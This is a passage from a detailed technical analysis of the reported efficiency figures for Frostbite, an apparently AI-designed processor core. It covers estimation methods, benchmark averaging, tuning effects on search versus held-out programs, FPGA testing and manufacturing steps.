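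| Arcmodel, a model of the whole chip | A precise description of the design, and a program to run | The program's result and an estimate of its speed | The clock speed, and any delays the model leaves out |
| RTL | The design, written as circuit code | An exact count of clock cycles in simulation | Clock speed, power and area |
| Synthesis | RTL and a factory's library of logic gates | A list of gates, their area and a first clock speed (800 MHz) | The length of the wires |
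| Layout | The gates and memory blocks | The position of every part and wire, and a final clock speed (500 MHz) | How manufactured transistors will behave |

Neither TechSpot nor Faisal reports which clock speed the headline ratios assume, which stage supplied the cycle counts, power and area, or whether the reference core went through the same tools. Some of these choices could change the ratios by a few per cent, and others by a factor of three.

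### The deleted specification

The agents based their 141-page specification on small Python models, and the team deleted the specification after the first RTL. Architect Labs describes it as a starting point that covered the programming model, the runtime (which manages a program while it runs), the main blocks of the chip, requirements, and findings from earlier experiments.

A Python model can produce numbers that are physically impossible. For example, it might let a tile read eight values from its memory in one cycle. A real memory block usually has one or two ports, each handling one access per cycle, so those reads would take four or eight cycles. Extra ports would make the memory larger and slower. Writing the design in RTL exposes such mistakes because the designer has to specify what each circuit does in every cycle.

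### Arcmodel

Faisal reports that the team wrote Arcmodel in ASL, a specification language it developed to keep the agents from drifting into ambiguous natural language. For example, "an idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour" doesn't specify what happens when two idle tiles pick the same neighbour at once. A specification language can force the writer to define what happens in such cases, and a computer can then run the description.

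(Another language has the same abbreviation. Intel Labs maintains tools for the Architecture Specification Language, which originated at Arm and defines instruction sets precisely enough for a computer to execute the definitions.)

A software model leaves out most of the circuit detail, so it can run tens of times faster than an RTL simulation, which makes a broad search practical. For Redwood, the company's earlier chip, rebuilding and rechecking the hardware after a change to the specification took up to 48 hours, and longer for some runs on the complete chip, according to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026). At 48 hours each, testing Frostbite's 58 ideas one after another would take 116 days.

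A program may take a different number of cycles in the model than in the circuits. For example, if an interaction takes five cycles in the model, but one in five waits an extra cycle for a memory port in the RTL, the average rises to 5.2 cycles and the program takes 4% longer than predicted. Arm compiles its cycle models directly from RTL, which keeps their cycle counts exact. The team wrote Arcmodel in a separate language, so its accuracy depends on how carefully they compared it with the RTL.

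The programs are small enough that the company could have counted cycles for the final evaluation by simulating the RTL. If the reduced LU program takes one cycle for each of its 175,000 arithmetic operations, a simulator that runs 10,000 cycles a second would finish it in about 18 seconds. RTL counts would be more reliable than Arcmodel's, at least for activity inside the quad.

### Synthesis and layout

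RTL determines what happens in each clock cycle but not how long a cycle lasts. Synthesis software translates the RTL into logic gates from a library, which lists the area, delay and energy use of each gate. Large memories are ready-made blocks with their own figures. These matter a great deal for Frostbite, which relies on small memories next to each tile.

Layout software then places every gate, draws the wires and adds a network of buffers to distribute the clock signal. Synthesis can only estimate wire lengths, and signals take longer to travel along longer wires. Frostbite reached 800 MHz at synthesis but only 500 MHz in the final layout. The slowest path through the circuits takes 0.75 nanoseconds longer than synthesis predicted, which lengthens each clock cycle from 1.25 to 2 nanoseconds. Long wires are a common cause of such a drop, but the two figures may also assume different voltages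 or temperatures.

Layout usually increases the area too, because designers leave gaps between gates to make room for wires. If gates and memories fill 70% of a layout, 0.792 square millimetres of them take up 1.13 square millimetres of chip. If the quad's area came from synthesis and the reference core's from a finished layout, correcting for this would shrink Frostbite's lead in performance per area from 8.77 to 6.1. If both areas came from the same stage, most of this error would cancel out.

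Faisal and Dosi, in *Frostbite, la CPU progettata dall'AI promette 4,59x per watt* (2026), both report that the design targets a 7-nanometre process. Several factories have processes with that name, and their gates differ in size, speed and energy use. Researchers also use ASAP7, a realistic 7-nanometre design kit for a process that no factory runs. A factory's own kit would make the estimates more reliable, because factories check their kits against measurements of real transistors.

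### How designers estimate power

A chip uses power in two main ways. Switching power charges and discharges the wires and transistors as signals change between 0 and 1. Leakage is current that seeps through transistors even when nothing changes. The total is

power = α × C × V² × f + leakage

Here C is the total capacitance, which measures how much charge the circuits store at a given voltage, and α is the activity, the average share of that capacitance that the chip charges in each cycle. V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency.

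Designers find the activity by simulating a program and recording how often each signal changes. Assuming one typical rate for the whole chip is quicker but would suit Frostbite poorly. Its idle tiles power down, so activity and leakage should both vary widely between a parallel program such as matrix multiplication and a sequential one such as SHA-256.

The capacitance estimate depends on the design stage. Synthesis only estimates the wires and usually leaves out the clock network, and both add capacitance. If the finished layout has 25% more capacitance than the synthesis estimate, switching energy rises by 25%. A 4.59-fold lead based on synthesis would then fall to about 3.7-fold, if leakage is small and the reference core's figure already includes its finished wires and clock network.

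Voltage matters even more because the formula squares it, so a fair comparison needs either the same voltage for both processors or a good reason for the difference.

### 800 or 500 MHz

A lower clock speed reduces switching power but makes the program take longer, so the total switching energy stays the same. Leakage energy increases because current leaks for longer. The table shows a program of one million cycles on an imaginary chip with an activity of 0.1, a capacitance of 1 nanofarad, a voltage of 0.8 volts and 8 milliwatts of leakage.

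| | 800 MHz | 500 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 1.25 ms | 2 ms |
| Switching power | 51 mW | 32 mW |
| Switching energy | 64 µJ | 64 µJ |
| Leakage energy | 10 µJ | 16 µJ |
| Total energy | 74 µJ | 80 µJ |

The program uses 8% more energy at 500 MHz. If Frostbite had the same share of leakage and the headline ratio assumed 800 MHz, its lead in performance per watt would fall from 4.59 to about 4.2 at the clock speed of the final layout. With three times as much leakage, it would fall to about 3.9. (The lower clock speed would not allow a lower voltage here, because 500 MHz is what the layout reached at the voltage the designers assumed.)

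Performance per area would change much more. Speed falls in proportion to the clock, so an 8.77x lead at 800 MHz would become 5.5x at 500 MHz. If the company already used 500 MHz, neither ratio needs this correction.

The reference core's clock speed matters just as much. The reported areas and performance per area imply that the quad is 7.8 times as fast as the reference core. If both run at the same clock speed, each tile does 1.9 times as much work per cycle as that core. But small in-order cores in 7-nanometre phone chips have much higher clock speeds than Frostbite, and those in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855 reach about 1.8 GHz. To be 7.8 times as fast as a 1.8 GHz core, a 500 MHz quad would have to do 28 times as much work per cycle, or seven times as much per tile, which would be remarkable for a tile less than a quarter of the core's size.

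The company therefore probably compared the two at similar clock speeds. Chip designers often do this to separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of clock speed. For example, Intel's *Performance Index* (2026) lists a 19% average improvement for a new core over an older one at the same clock speed.

Clock speed also matters to customers, however. If the reference core can run at 1.8 GHz and Frostbite only at 500 MHz, Frostbite's lead falls from 7.8-fold at equal clocks to 2.2-fold in speed, and from 8.77-fold to 2.4-fold in performance per area. These estimates are low because a faster clock does not shorten the time a core waits for distant memory. Frostbite's lead in performance per watt would probably grow, since the reference core would need a higher voltage to run at 1.8 GHz.

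Efficiency comparisons depend strongly on these settings. In 2021, Intel compared its new Efficient-core with a single core of its older Skylake design. At the same power, the new core delivered 40% more performance, making it 1.4 times as efficient. At the same performance, it used less than 40% of the power, making it more than 2.5 times as efficient. An efficiency ratio for two cores therefore means little without their clock speeds and voltages.

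### Estimates for the reference core

The fairest method would put the reference core's RTL through the same synthesis and layout software as Frostbite's, with the same 7-nanometre library and voltage, and then run the same 25 programs. If the library understated every gate's energy by 20%, the error would affect both processors and largely cancel out in the ratio. Suppliers often license cores as RTL, so the company may have been able to do this.

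Published data would be a weaker basis. A supplier may give a single power figure, measured on one program, but a core draws different amounts of power when it multiplies matrices and when it waits for memory. Using that figure for all 25 programs would overstate the reference core's efficiency on some and understate it on others.

The data might also come from an older process. Suppose a core occupies 2 square millimetres, half of it logic and half memory, and that a move to 7 nanometres shrinks logic threefold but memory only 2.5-fold. The new area would be 0.73 square millimetres. Dividing the whole area by three would give 0.67, which is 9% too small and would understate Frostbite's lead in performance per area. Power is harder to scale because it also depends on voltage and on how the designers balanced speed against leakage.

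In an earlier comparison, the company estimated that its Redwood chip had 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. The Jetson figures came from benchmarks of the real product, while Redwood's were projections. The company ran Redwood on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, at 250 MHz and projected its speed and power in Samsung's 8-nanometre process, which Nvidia also used.

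An FPGA is a good way to count cycles because it can run a design for billions of them. But it uses far more power than a fixed chip with the same function, so the power figure still depends on a model. Power measurements of a real product can include memory chips and voltage conversion losses, and the comparison favours the new chip if its projection leaves those out. The same problem would arise if the company compared a modelled quad with a measured reference core.

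### Memory outside the quad

A quad contains its own level-3 cache, but data and programs normally start in separate memory chips (DRAM). A simulation can include a detailed model of the DRAM, add a fixed delay to every access or assume that all the data are already on the chip.

This choice can matter even for small programs. The 32 KiB matrix in the reduced LU program fits in a cache, but the processor still has to load it once, which takes 512 transfers of 64 bytes. If each transfer takes 100 nanoseconds and the processor waits for one to finish before requesting the next, loading takes 51 microseconds.

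Suppose the reference core runs at 500 MHz and takes 350 microseconds for the calculation itself, while the quad takes 45. If the simulation leaves out loading time, the quad is 7.8 times as fast. Including the 51 microseconds that each processor spends on loading raises the totals to 401 and 96 microseconds, so the quad is only 4.2 times as fast. Loading more than doubles the quad's time but adds only 15% to the core's.

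This is close to the worst case, because real processors overlap many transfers. Frostbite could overlap them especially well if it has other active pairs to rewrite while it waits. A DRAM access also uses roughly a hundred times as much energy as an access to a small on-chip memory. DRAM energy would be similar for both processors if they moved the same data, so including it would narrow Frostbite's lead in performance per watt.

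### Checking that the design works

The benchmark figures also depend on the design being correct, because a processor that gives wrong answers can still look fast and efficient. Fixing a fault can increase the area by adding circuits, or reduce the clock speed by lengthening the slowest path.

Architect Labs says its AI systems both designed and verified Frostbite. More is known about the checks on Redwood, which the company says its AI designed and fully verified in under two weeks (Architect Labs' announcement of August 2026). According to 凤凰网, the tests reached more than 95% code coverage and more than 95% functional coverage in every block. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercised, and functional coverage is the share of listed situations, such as a full queue or two simultaneous requests, that the tests produced. The company found no faults in the first RTL when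 moving it from simulation to the FPGA.

High coverage does not rule out faults, because a line of code can work in one situation and fail in another. Tests also cannot cover every possible input. Two 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Formal verification can cover all of them at once. Software treats the circuit as a set of logical statements and looks for a proof that a property always holds, or for an input that breaks it. For Redwood, the company used its own formal verification software alongside commercial tools. Downing's article on Frostbite also lists "formal proof" as a topic.

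One property worth proving in Frostbite is that exactly one tile rewrites each active pair. If two tiles took the same pair from a busy neighbour, the program could use a value twice, and if neither took it, the program might never finish. A proof would cover every possible timing, including rare coincidences that tests would probably miss. But it would cover only the properties someone had written down, so a fault could still go undetected if a property were missing or wrong.

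The hardware can also be checked against a simple software version. The order of rewriting in an interaction net affects neither the answer nor the total number of interactions, so both should match if the two versions use the same rules. If the software takes 3,183 interactions to solve the five-queens puzzle and the RTL takes 3,184, one of them has a fault.

Designers also check that each later stage preserves the design. Equivalence-checking software proves that the gates from synthesis compute the same functions as the RTL. Other tools confirm that the layout has the intended connections, follows the factory's rules and lets every signal arrive on time. These checks can establish that the chip should work at 500 MHz, but they do not test the power estimate.

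### How accurate such estimates have been

Large chip companies also publish efficiency figures before their products go on sale. Intel's figures for the Efficient-core came from "internal architecture simulation", and the company warns that results may vary as designs change. Intel can calibrate its models against earlier products. It made one estimate for its Sapphire Rapids server processor by measuring the previous generation, Ice Lake, and scaling the results with a model. Frostbite has no earlier chip of its kind to measure.

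Studies of finished processors give some idea of how large the errors in such estimates can be. *Measuring Experimental Error in Microprocessor Simulation* (Desikan, Burger and Keckler, 2001) compared a software model with a real computer with an Alpha 21264 processor. After corrections, the model's average error was 2% on 21 tiny test programs but just under 20% on larger programs from the SPEC suite, where it had been 40% before.

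Li and colleagues (2009) compared power estimates from *McPAT*, their widely used model, with published figures for four finished processors. The estimates of total power were 11% to 23% too low.

If Frostbite drew 30% more power than estimated, its lead over the reference core in performance per watt would fall from 4.59 times to 3.5 times. If programs also took 20% longer, the lead would fall to 2.9 times. Both results assume that the reference core's figures are exact, so they contain no errors that could offset Frostbite's.

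Both studies tested models that describe a processor in less detail than RTL or a finished layout. If Frostbite's figures came from its RTL and final layout, they should be more accurate than the estimates in those studies. Errors as large as the ones the studies found would shrink the lead in performance per watt but not eliminate it. The lead in performance per area is less certain. Even if every estimate is accurate, it could fall to about 2.4 if the reference core can run at 1.8 GHz.

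## The results, program by program

Frostbite had better performance per watt than the reference core on all 25 programs. In the held-out set, its lead was 23.12-fold on 2D convolution, which filters an image, but only 1.15-fold on a recursive Fibonacci program. Faisal reports an average lead of 6.02-fold on the search set, 3.83-fold on the held-out set and 4.59-fold overall.

| Programs | Performance per watt (reference core = 1) | Energy per run (reference core = 100%) |
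|---|---|---|
| 2D convolution | 23.12 | 4% |
| 10 search programs, average | 6.02 | 17% |
| All 25 programs, average | 4.59 | 22% |
| 15 held-out programs, average | 3.83 | 26% |
| Recursive Fibonacci | 1.15 | 87% |

The energy column is the inverse of the score. Frostbite saves 96% of the reference core's energy on convolution and 13% on Fibonacci.

### Why the averages are geometric

An ordinary average of ratios depends on which processor is the reference. For convolution and Fibonacci alone, Frostbite's ratios of 23.12 and 1.15 average 12.1, which suggests that it is 12 times as efficient as the other core. If Frostbite is the reference instead, the other core's ratios are 1/23.12 and 1/1.15. These average 0.46, which suggests that Frostbite is only 2.2 times as efficient.

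The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. The square root of 23.12 × 1.15 is 5.16, and swapping the processors gives exactly 1/5.16.

Each of the other two averages gives the energy saving for a particular mix of the two programs. If they are run in proportions that make their total energy use equal on Frostbite, switching from the reference core cuts energy use 12.1-fold. If their total energy use is equal on the reference core instead, the saving is 2.2-fold, because Fibonacci then accounts for nearly all the energy that Frostbite uses.

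The same effect applies to the full list. If each of the 25 programs used the same energy on the reference core, Frostbite would use between 25% and 48% of the reference core's total energy. The saving would be 2.1-fold to 4.1-fold, less than the headline 4.59. This range follows from the highest score, the lowest score and the averages of the two sets.

The overall average combines the two sets in proportion to their size:

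6.02^(10/25) × 3.83^(15/25) = 2.05 × 2.24 = 4.59

The published averages are therefore consistent with each other. TechSpot points out that the headline figure depends on the programs the agents used to tune the design. Including those ten programs raises the average by 20%, from 3.83 to 4.59.

### The weight of a single program

Convolution scored far enough above the average to noticeably raise the results by itself. Without it, the overall lead falls to 4.29-fold and the held-out lead to 3.37-fold. Fibonacci, by contrast, lowers the average.

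| Left out | Average of the other programs | Average of the other held-out programs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.59 | 3.83 |
| 2D convolution | 4.29 | 3.37 |
| Recursive Fibonacci | 4.86 | 4.17 |
| Both | 4.54 | 3.66 |

Removing the highest and lowest scores barely changes the overall average, so the headline figure does not depend on one extreme result. The held-out average covers fewer programs, so each result affects it more, and convolution raises it by 14%. With an arithmetic average, convolution would have raised it by 39% if the other 14 held-out programs had all scored 3.37.

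The convolution result should still count, since image filtering is a common task. But customers whose programs do little arithmetic of this kind should expect results closer to the lower figures.

### Why the lead is smaller on the held-out programs

The average score on the search set is 1.57 times the average on the held-out set. Tuning, the different mix of programs in the two sets, and luck could each explain part of the difference.

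The different mix of program groups probably explains little of the gap between the search and held-out averages. Parallel programs make up 30% of the search set and 20% of the held-out set. If they scored four times as high as every other program, this difference would raise the search average by only 15% relative to the held-out average (4^0.1 ≈ 1.15). To produce the whole gap, they would have to score about 90 times as high as the rest, but the highest score is only 20 times the lowest. Other scoring patterns could explain more of the gap, but they would require sequential programs to score near the top and staged programs near the bottom, which is unlikely for a design meant to exploit parallel work.

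Luck is harder to rule out, because programs within a group can also differ greatly. Moving a single program from one set to the other, with its score unchanged, has a large effect:

- With Fibonacci in the search set, the averages would be 5.18 and 4.17, and the gap would shrink to 1.24-fold.
- With convolution in the search set, they would be 6.80 and 3.37, and the gap would grow to 2.02-fold.

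A rough statistical test gives a similar picture. The two extreme scores and the average imply that a held-out program typically differs from the average by a factor of at least 1.8. Suppose that the search programs vary by the same factor and that tuning had no effect. A gap of 1.57-fold or more, in either direction, would then occur by chance about 7% of the time. If the typical factor is 2.2, the probability rises to about 18%. (The test treats the programs as random draws, although people chose them. If the search scores lie closer together than the held-out scores, luck becomes a less likely explanation.)

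Tuning could easily account for the gap. The agents kept 37 design ideas after measuring their effect on the search programs. If each idea improved the search average by about 1.2% more than the held-out average, the differences would compound to a 1.57-fold gap. A compiler change that suits one program's loops, or a memory sized for one program's data, could have such an effect. Tuning is therefore the most likely main cause, though luck may have added to the gap or hidden part of it.

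Most of the advantage carried over to programs the agents had never used. One of these, convolution, had the highest score of all, although it closely resembles matrix multiplication, which was in the search set.

The average search score of 6.02 is more useful to a customer who commissions a chip from Architect Labs and supplies the programs in advance, because the design is tuned to those programs. For someone who wants to run other programs on a finished Frostbite chip, the average held-out score of 3.83 is a better guide.

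Even that score is uncertain as a forecast. By the same rough statistics, the average lead across many similar untuned programs could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and a single new program could score anywhere from about 1 to 14. Both ranges assume the smallest spread that the known scores allow, so the true ranges are probably wider.

### Speed and power behind the two ratios

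PC Format's *AI zaprojektowało zupełnie nowy procesor* (2026) also gives the 8.77-fold lead in performance per area. On average, the quad is estimated to be 7.8 times as fast as the reference core (8.77 × 0.792 / 0.895) and to draw 1.7 times the power (7.8 / 4.59). These estimates assume that the company used the reported areas, and that both headline ratios are geometric means over the same 25 programs at the same clock speeds. The calculation is exact under those assumptions because dividing one geometric mean by another gives the geometric mean of the individual quotients, which isn't generally true of ordinary averages.

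The same method gives rough speeds for individual programs. If the quad drew its average power on both extremes, it ran convolution about 39 times as fast as the reference core (23.12 × 1.7) and Fibonacci about 1.9 times as fast. Its power probably varied, since idle tiles power down. A program that keeps all four tiles busy should draw more power than average, so convolution may have run even faster.

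On Fibonacci, four tiles would be about twice as fast as one reference core, so each tile would be about half as fast as the core. On convolution, each tile would be nearly ten times as fast as the core.

### What parallel work can explain

Running work in parallel saves time, but it doesn't necessarily save much energy. Four tiles that each do a quarter of the work perform the same operations as one tile doing all of it, so the operations use the same amount of energy. Finishing sooner does reduce the energy lost to leakage and the energy used by shared parts such as the level-3 cache.

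The table below uses the reported areas, with invented power and speed figures to show the effect. Each tile is as fast as the reference core. A busy tile draws 0.4 units of power, compared with 1 for the reference core. The shared parts of the quad draw 0.2 units, and idle tiles draw nothing.

| | Sequential program, one tile busy | Parallel program, four tiles busy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (reference core = 1) | 1 | 4 |
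| Power | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Performance per watt | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Performance per area | 1.1 | 4.5 |

Using all four tiles quadruples performance per area but raises performance per watt by only a third. This may be one reason Frostbite's average lead is larger per area than per watt.

It also means that parallelism alone cannot explain why convolution scored 20 times as high as Fibonacci. Most of that difference must come from how much energy each processor uses to do the same work. Neither Faisal nor TechSpot reports that the company explained individual scores, so the following account is an inference from how the programs work.

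### Why convolution gains so much

A common form of 2D convolution slides a three-by-three grid of weights over an image. At each position, it multiplies each of the nine pixels under the grid by its matching weight and adds the results to get one new pixel. The calculation contains no decisions that depend on the data, and each new pixel can be computed independently of the others.

The work also divides neatly among four tiles. If each tile produces a quarter of a 64 by 64 image, or 1,024 pixels, it needs the 1,024 input pixels in its own quarter and 65 more from the edges of its neighbours' quarters. Only about 6% of the data it reads therefore comes from another tile's share, and the rest can stay in its local memory.

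A conventional core without vector instructions needs about 30 instructions for each new pixel: nine loads, nine multiplications, eight additions, one store and a few more to run the loop. In a small core, most of an instruction's energy goes into fetching and decoding it and moving numbers in and out of registers and caches, and only a small part goes into the arithmetic. A design that avoids these other steps can therefore save a lot of energy on a program that repeats the same simple arithmetic.

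Even so, a score of 23.12 is surprisingly high. At that score, Frostbite computes a new pixel with the energy the reference core uses for about 1.3 instructions (30 / 23.12). That leaves little energy for building, connecting and freeing nodes for each of the nine multiplications. The estimated tenfold speedup is just as hard to achieve. If the reference core completes one instruction per cycle, it needs 30 cycles per pixel. At the same clock speed, a tile ten times as fast has only three cycles for the nine multiplications, so it has to perform three per cycle.

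One possible explanation is that the compiler combines many multiplications and additions into a single interaction, which each tile carries out with several multipliers. This would fit a design that agents had tuned on matrix multiplication. If so, much of the score would come from efficient arithmetic hardware, which a conventional core can also have in the form of a vector unit.

Another possibility is that the reference core ran inefficient code. If it needed 100 instructions per pixel instead of 30, a tile would have about ten cycles for nine multiplications, so one multiplier would be enough. The energy per pixel would equal that of 4.3 instructions, which is also easier to achieve.

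The convolution score is therefore the most likely to change with better software for the reference core. If four-lane vector instructions made that core four times as efficient on convolution, Frostbite's lead on the program would fall from 23.12 times to 5.8 times. The held-out average would drop from 3.83 to 3.5, even if no other program benefited.

### Why Fibonacci gains so little

Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. The recursive program finds the 20th number by calling itself to find the 19th and the 18th, each of which requires two more calls, and so on down to the first numbers, which it knows. This takes 21,891 calls, because the program recomputes the same small numbers many times. (A simple loop would need only 19 additions, so the recursive version is useful mainly as a test of function calls.)

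The two calls inside each call are independent, and the longest chain is 20 calls down followed by 19 additions on the way back. So on average more than 500 calls could run at once, far more than four tiles can use.

But each call does very little arithmetic. It checks whether it has reached one of the first numbers, subtracts 1 and 2 from its input for the next two calls, and adds their results. Most of the work is managing the calls. In an interaction net, every call must build a new copy of the function's graph, connect it and free the old nodes. The call also uses its input three times, once for the check and once for each subtraction, so it needs copying nodes that a conventional core doesn't need.

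Fibonacci also suits an in-order core. The program is tiny and has at most 20 calls open at a time, so all its data fit in the nearest cache. The core rarely waits for memory and so avoids the long stalls that hurt in-order designs most. It still has to save and restore registers around each call, which may be why Frostbite keeps a small lead.

The order of the calls could affect Frostbite's energy use too. It doesn't change the number of interactions in a net, but it can change how many nodes exist at once. If the tiles opened every call as soon as possible, about 5,000 calls would be open at the same time, and their nodes might overflow the local memories into the level-3 cache. If each tile finished one branch before opening the next, it would need only about 20 open calls. PC Format reports that each tile processes its own tasks before taking any from its neighbours. This should limit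 traffic between tiles, but it doesn't determine the order of tasks within a tile.

Vector instructions would hardly help the reference core on this program, because it consists of calls and decisions instead of long runs of identical arithmetic. The low score is therefore less sensitive to compiler settings than the high one, but ordinary optimisation could still matter. A compiler that inlines a few levels of calls would remove some of the overhead, and the 1.15-fold lead would disappear if the reference core became 15% more efficient.

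### What the two extremes suggest about other programs

If this account is right, the amount of useful arithmetic per decision, call or copy should predict performance per watt better than the amount of parallel work does. Matrix multiplication and PCA should score well because they repeat simple arithmetic in a fixed pattern. Quicksort and the k-d tree split into many parallel branches, as Fibonacci does, but they spend more of their time comparing and moving data, so they could score well above 1.15.

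Sequential programs don't necessarily score badly either. A biquad filter uses each new sample in several multiplications, so its arithmetic could take little energy on Frostbite even if only one tile is active. Such a program would gain little per unit area because the three idle tiles still take up space. JSON parsing branches at almost every character, so it would probably score lower on both measures.

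These predictions are easy to test against the scores for individual programs. If the programs most similar to Fibonacci score high and matrix multiplication scores low, the explanation is wrong.

### Where the energy savings could come from

Architect Labs expects much of the saving to come from small local memories, but the scores limit how much these can explain. A 4.59-fold lead requires Frostbite to use 78% less energy than the reference core. If caches and memory account for half of the reference core's energy use, eliminating that half would give only a twofold lead. The rest of the saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as using less energy to fetch and decode instructions.

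PC Format reproduces the company's chart of how Frostbite's energy use is divided among the processor's parts. The chart doesn't show how much energy Frostbite saves, since that also depends on how much the reference core uses for the same job. If level-3 cache accesses took up 30% of Frostbite's energy, for example, they would use only about 7% as much as the whole reference core, because Frostbite's total is 22% of the reference core's.

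Designers can use ablations to show which features matter, by removing one feature, rerunning the programs and seeing how far the scores fall. The company's timeline of the Frostbite project ends with such tests. Two obvious features to test this way are sharing work between tiles and powering down idle tiles.

The invented figures in the earlier table show why such results need careful interpretation. Suppose a parallel program starts on one tile, and an idle tile draws 0.1 units if it can't power down.

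| Features | Performance per watt | Performance per area |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| No powering down | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| No work sharing | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Removing the power-down feature alone changes nothing, because work sharing keeps every tile busy. Without work sharing, three tiles sit idle, and powering them down improves performance per watt by half. Testing each feature separately would therefore miss part of what they contribute together. In a sequential program, three tiles would be idle whether or not they could share work, so the result would be different.

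Ablations could also help explain why the held-out scores are lower. If removing a feature lowers scores on the search programs but not on the held-out programs, that feature probably fits the search set too closely. If most features help both sets by similar amounts, that would be evidence that the gap comes from differences between the programs rather than from tuning.

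## From layout to working hardware

Architect Labs plans to compare Frostbite with more CPUs, write an operating system for it, and publish its RTL and instruction set. It also plans an online service where anyone can run programs on an FPGA version of Frostbite. None of these plans requires a manufactured Frostbite chip. In an article dated 29 November, Dosi still described Frostbite as a model and a 7-nanometre layout, with no physical sample to test.

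Comparisons with more CPUs would help most if the company named them this time. Publishing the RTL would let outsiders check Frostbite's half of the comparison by simulating the 25 programs, counting the cycles, and estimating area and power with their own tools.

### Plans for manufacturing

According to Faisal's article, the company said that checking its figures against real silicon would take several tape-outs, each of which sends a finished layout to a factory. Near the end, the article says that the company "plans further tapeout loops" for this purpose.

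The earlier wording describes what a check would require, while the later one describes a commitment. "Further" also suggests that Frostbite has already been taped out, although the same article says no chip exists. The later sentence is probably a loose paraphrase of the earlier one. Neither Faisal nor TechSpot gives a date, a factory or a budget. TechSpot names the FPGA service as the next step.

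### What an FPGA can test

An FPGA contains many thousands of small lookup tables joined by programmable switches. Each table stores the output for every combination of a few inputs, so it can imitate any small group of logic gates. Engineers load a version of the RTL onto the FPGA, which then behaves like the design, cycle by cycle.

The main benefit of running Frostbite on an FPGA is speed. At 50 MHz, it would be 5,000 times as fast as a simulator that runs 10,000 cycles a second. At one arithmetic operation per cycle, the full-size SPLASH-2 LU program would take 1.8 seconds instead of two and a half hours. A benchmark of 500 billion cycles would take under three hours instead of a year and a half. Architect Labs could replace its reduced programs with full-size ones and run each program many times to look for rare faults, such as two tiles taking the same work.

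A public service would also bring in programs that neither the agents nor the company had chosen, and these would serve as a new held-out set.

An FPGA can undercount the cycles a program needs when it uses external memory, because the processor runs more slowly than on the real chip while the memory runs at its normal speed. A wait of 100 nanoseconds lasts 50 cycles at 500 MHz but only five at 50 MHz. For a program with one million cycles of calculation and 10,000 such waits, the FPGA would count 1.05 million cycles, while the manufactured chip would need 1.5 million. Engineers can correct this example by adding 45 cycles of delay to each memory access.

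An FPGA cannot measure the power, area or clock speed of a 7-nanometre chip, because its lookup tables and switches are much larger and slower than the gates they imitate. But counters in the FPGA can record how often each part of the design is active during a long program, and engineers can feed those counts into the power model to improve its estimate. The model would still supply the energy assumed for each event.

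### Redwood

Architect Labs already has one AI-made design, a version of its Redwood accelerator called Redwood Nano, running on an AMD Versal FPGA. According to Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the AI system designed the circuits and wrote the drivers and low-level software. Redwood Nano runs language models with billions of parameters, which is a demanding test of whether the hardware and software work together.

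Redwood is projected to deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, with 1.75 times the throughput at a little over half the power. If the manufactured chip's clock were 20% slower than projected, the throughput advantage would fall to 1.4 times. Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

Redwood makes it more credible that the company can get Frostbite running on an FPGA. It provides no evidence about whether the company's power estimates are accurate, because nobody has compared them with a manufactured Redwood chip.

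### From a GDS file to a measured chip

Several steps lie between a GDS file and a measurement of the chip's power. The times below are rough figures for a small test chip in an advanced process.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the layout | Engineers add connections to the outside, a clock source and test circuits, then run the factory's checks | Weeks to months |
| Masks | A mask maker turns the layers into patterned plates | Weeks |
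| Manufacture | The factory builds up the circuits on a wafer, layer by layer | About three months |
| Testing and packaging | The factory tests the chips for defects, and a packaging firm cuts them apart and mounts them | Weeks |
| Bring-up | Engineers switch the chip on, load small programs and look for faults | Days to months |
| Measurement | Engineers run the benchmarks at known voltages, clock speeds and temperatures | Weeks |

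The first step may take more work than the GDS file suggests. A quad cannot run alone because it needs a way to receive programs and data. If the layout used an academic design kit, engineers would also have to repeat synthesis and layout with a real factory's library.

Power needs particular attention before the masks are made. MLSysBook's *What the Architect Owns*, a textbook chapter on AI-assisted chip design, warns against treating a quick estimate of average power as sufficient evidence for a final commitment. An average can hide short peaks. When several idle Frostbite tiles wake at once, the sudden demand for current can pull down the supply voltage, which slows the gates and can cause errors. Heat is also a concern because Frostbite draws more power per square millimetre than the reference core.

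Once a chip has been made, a manufacturing test checks for defects that the factory introduced, and a functional test checks that the design does what its designers intended. For example, Purdue University's *Tape Outs* describes a small RISC-V microcontroller that passed its manufacturing test at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The university received packaged chips in September 2019, and functional testing followed.

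To measure energy, engineers would repeat the run about 22,000 times to fill a second, because a single 45-microsecond run is too short for an ordinary power meter. The quad needs its own power supply connection, or the measurement will include the rest of the chip. The fairest comparison would put the reference core on the same test chip, if its licence allowed, so that both processors share the same manufacturing process and temperature.

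### Why one tape-out would not be enough

A first chip might not work, and fixing most faults in its circuits would require new masks. If the chip worked but drew 30% more power than predicted, the company could raise its model's estimates by 30% to match, but it would need a second chip to test whether the corrected model predicts power reliably.

NextSilicon's *Arbel* describes a similar process for a conventional processor. The company built a cycle-accurate simulator, compared it with an FPGA version and then with a test chip, and used the results to plan its next generation with more confidence. It spoke publicly about the processor only after it had the test chip, while Architect Labs published its results at a much earlier stage.

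AI agents can shorten the design work between tape-outs, but not the time in the factory. Suppose one loop takes eight months, with four for design and testing and four for masks, manufacture and packaging. If agents did the design and testing ten times as fast, the loop would take 4.4 months, and three loops would still take more than a year.

### What manufacturing would cost

According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), bringing a new leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. A single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars. The paper adds that checking the design often accounts for more than half of total spending, because fixing a fault after manufacture is expensive.

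These figures are for complete commercial products made on the most advanced processes, and 7 nanometres is now an older one. Even so, Architect Labs' $24 million seed round would not pay for several full tape-outs at those prices.

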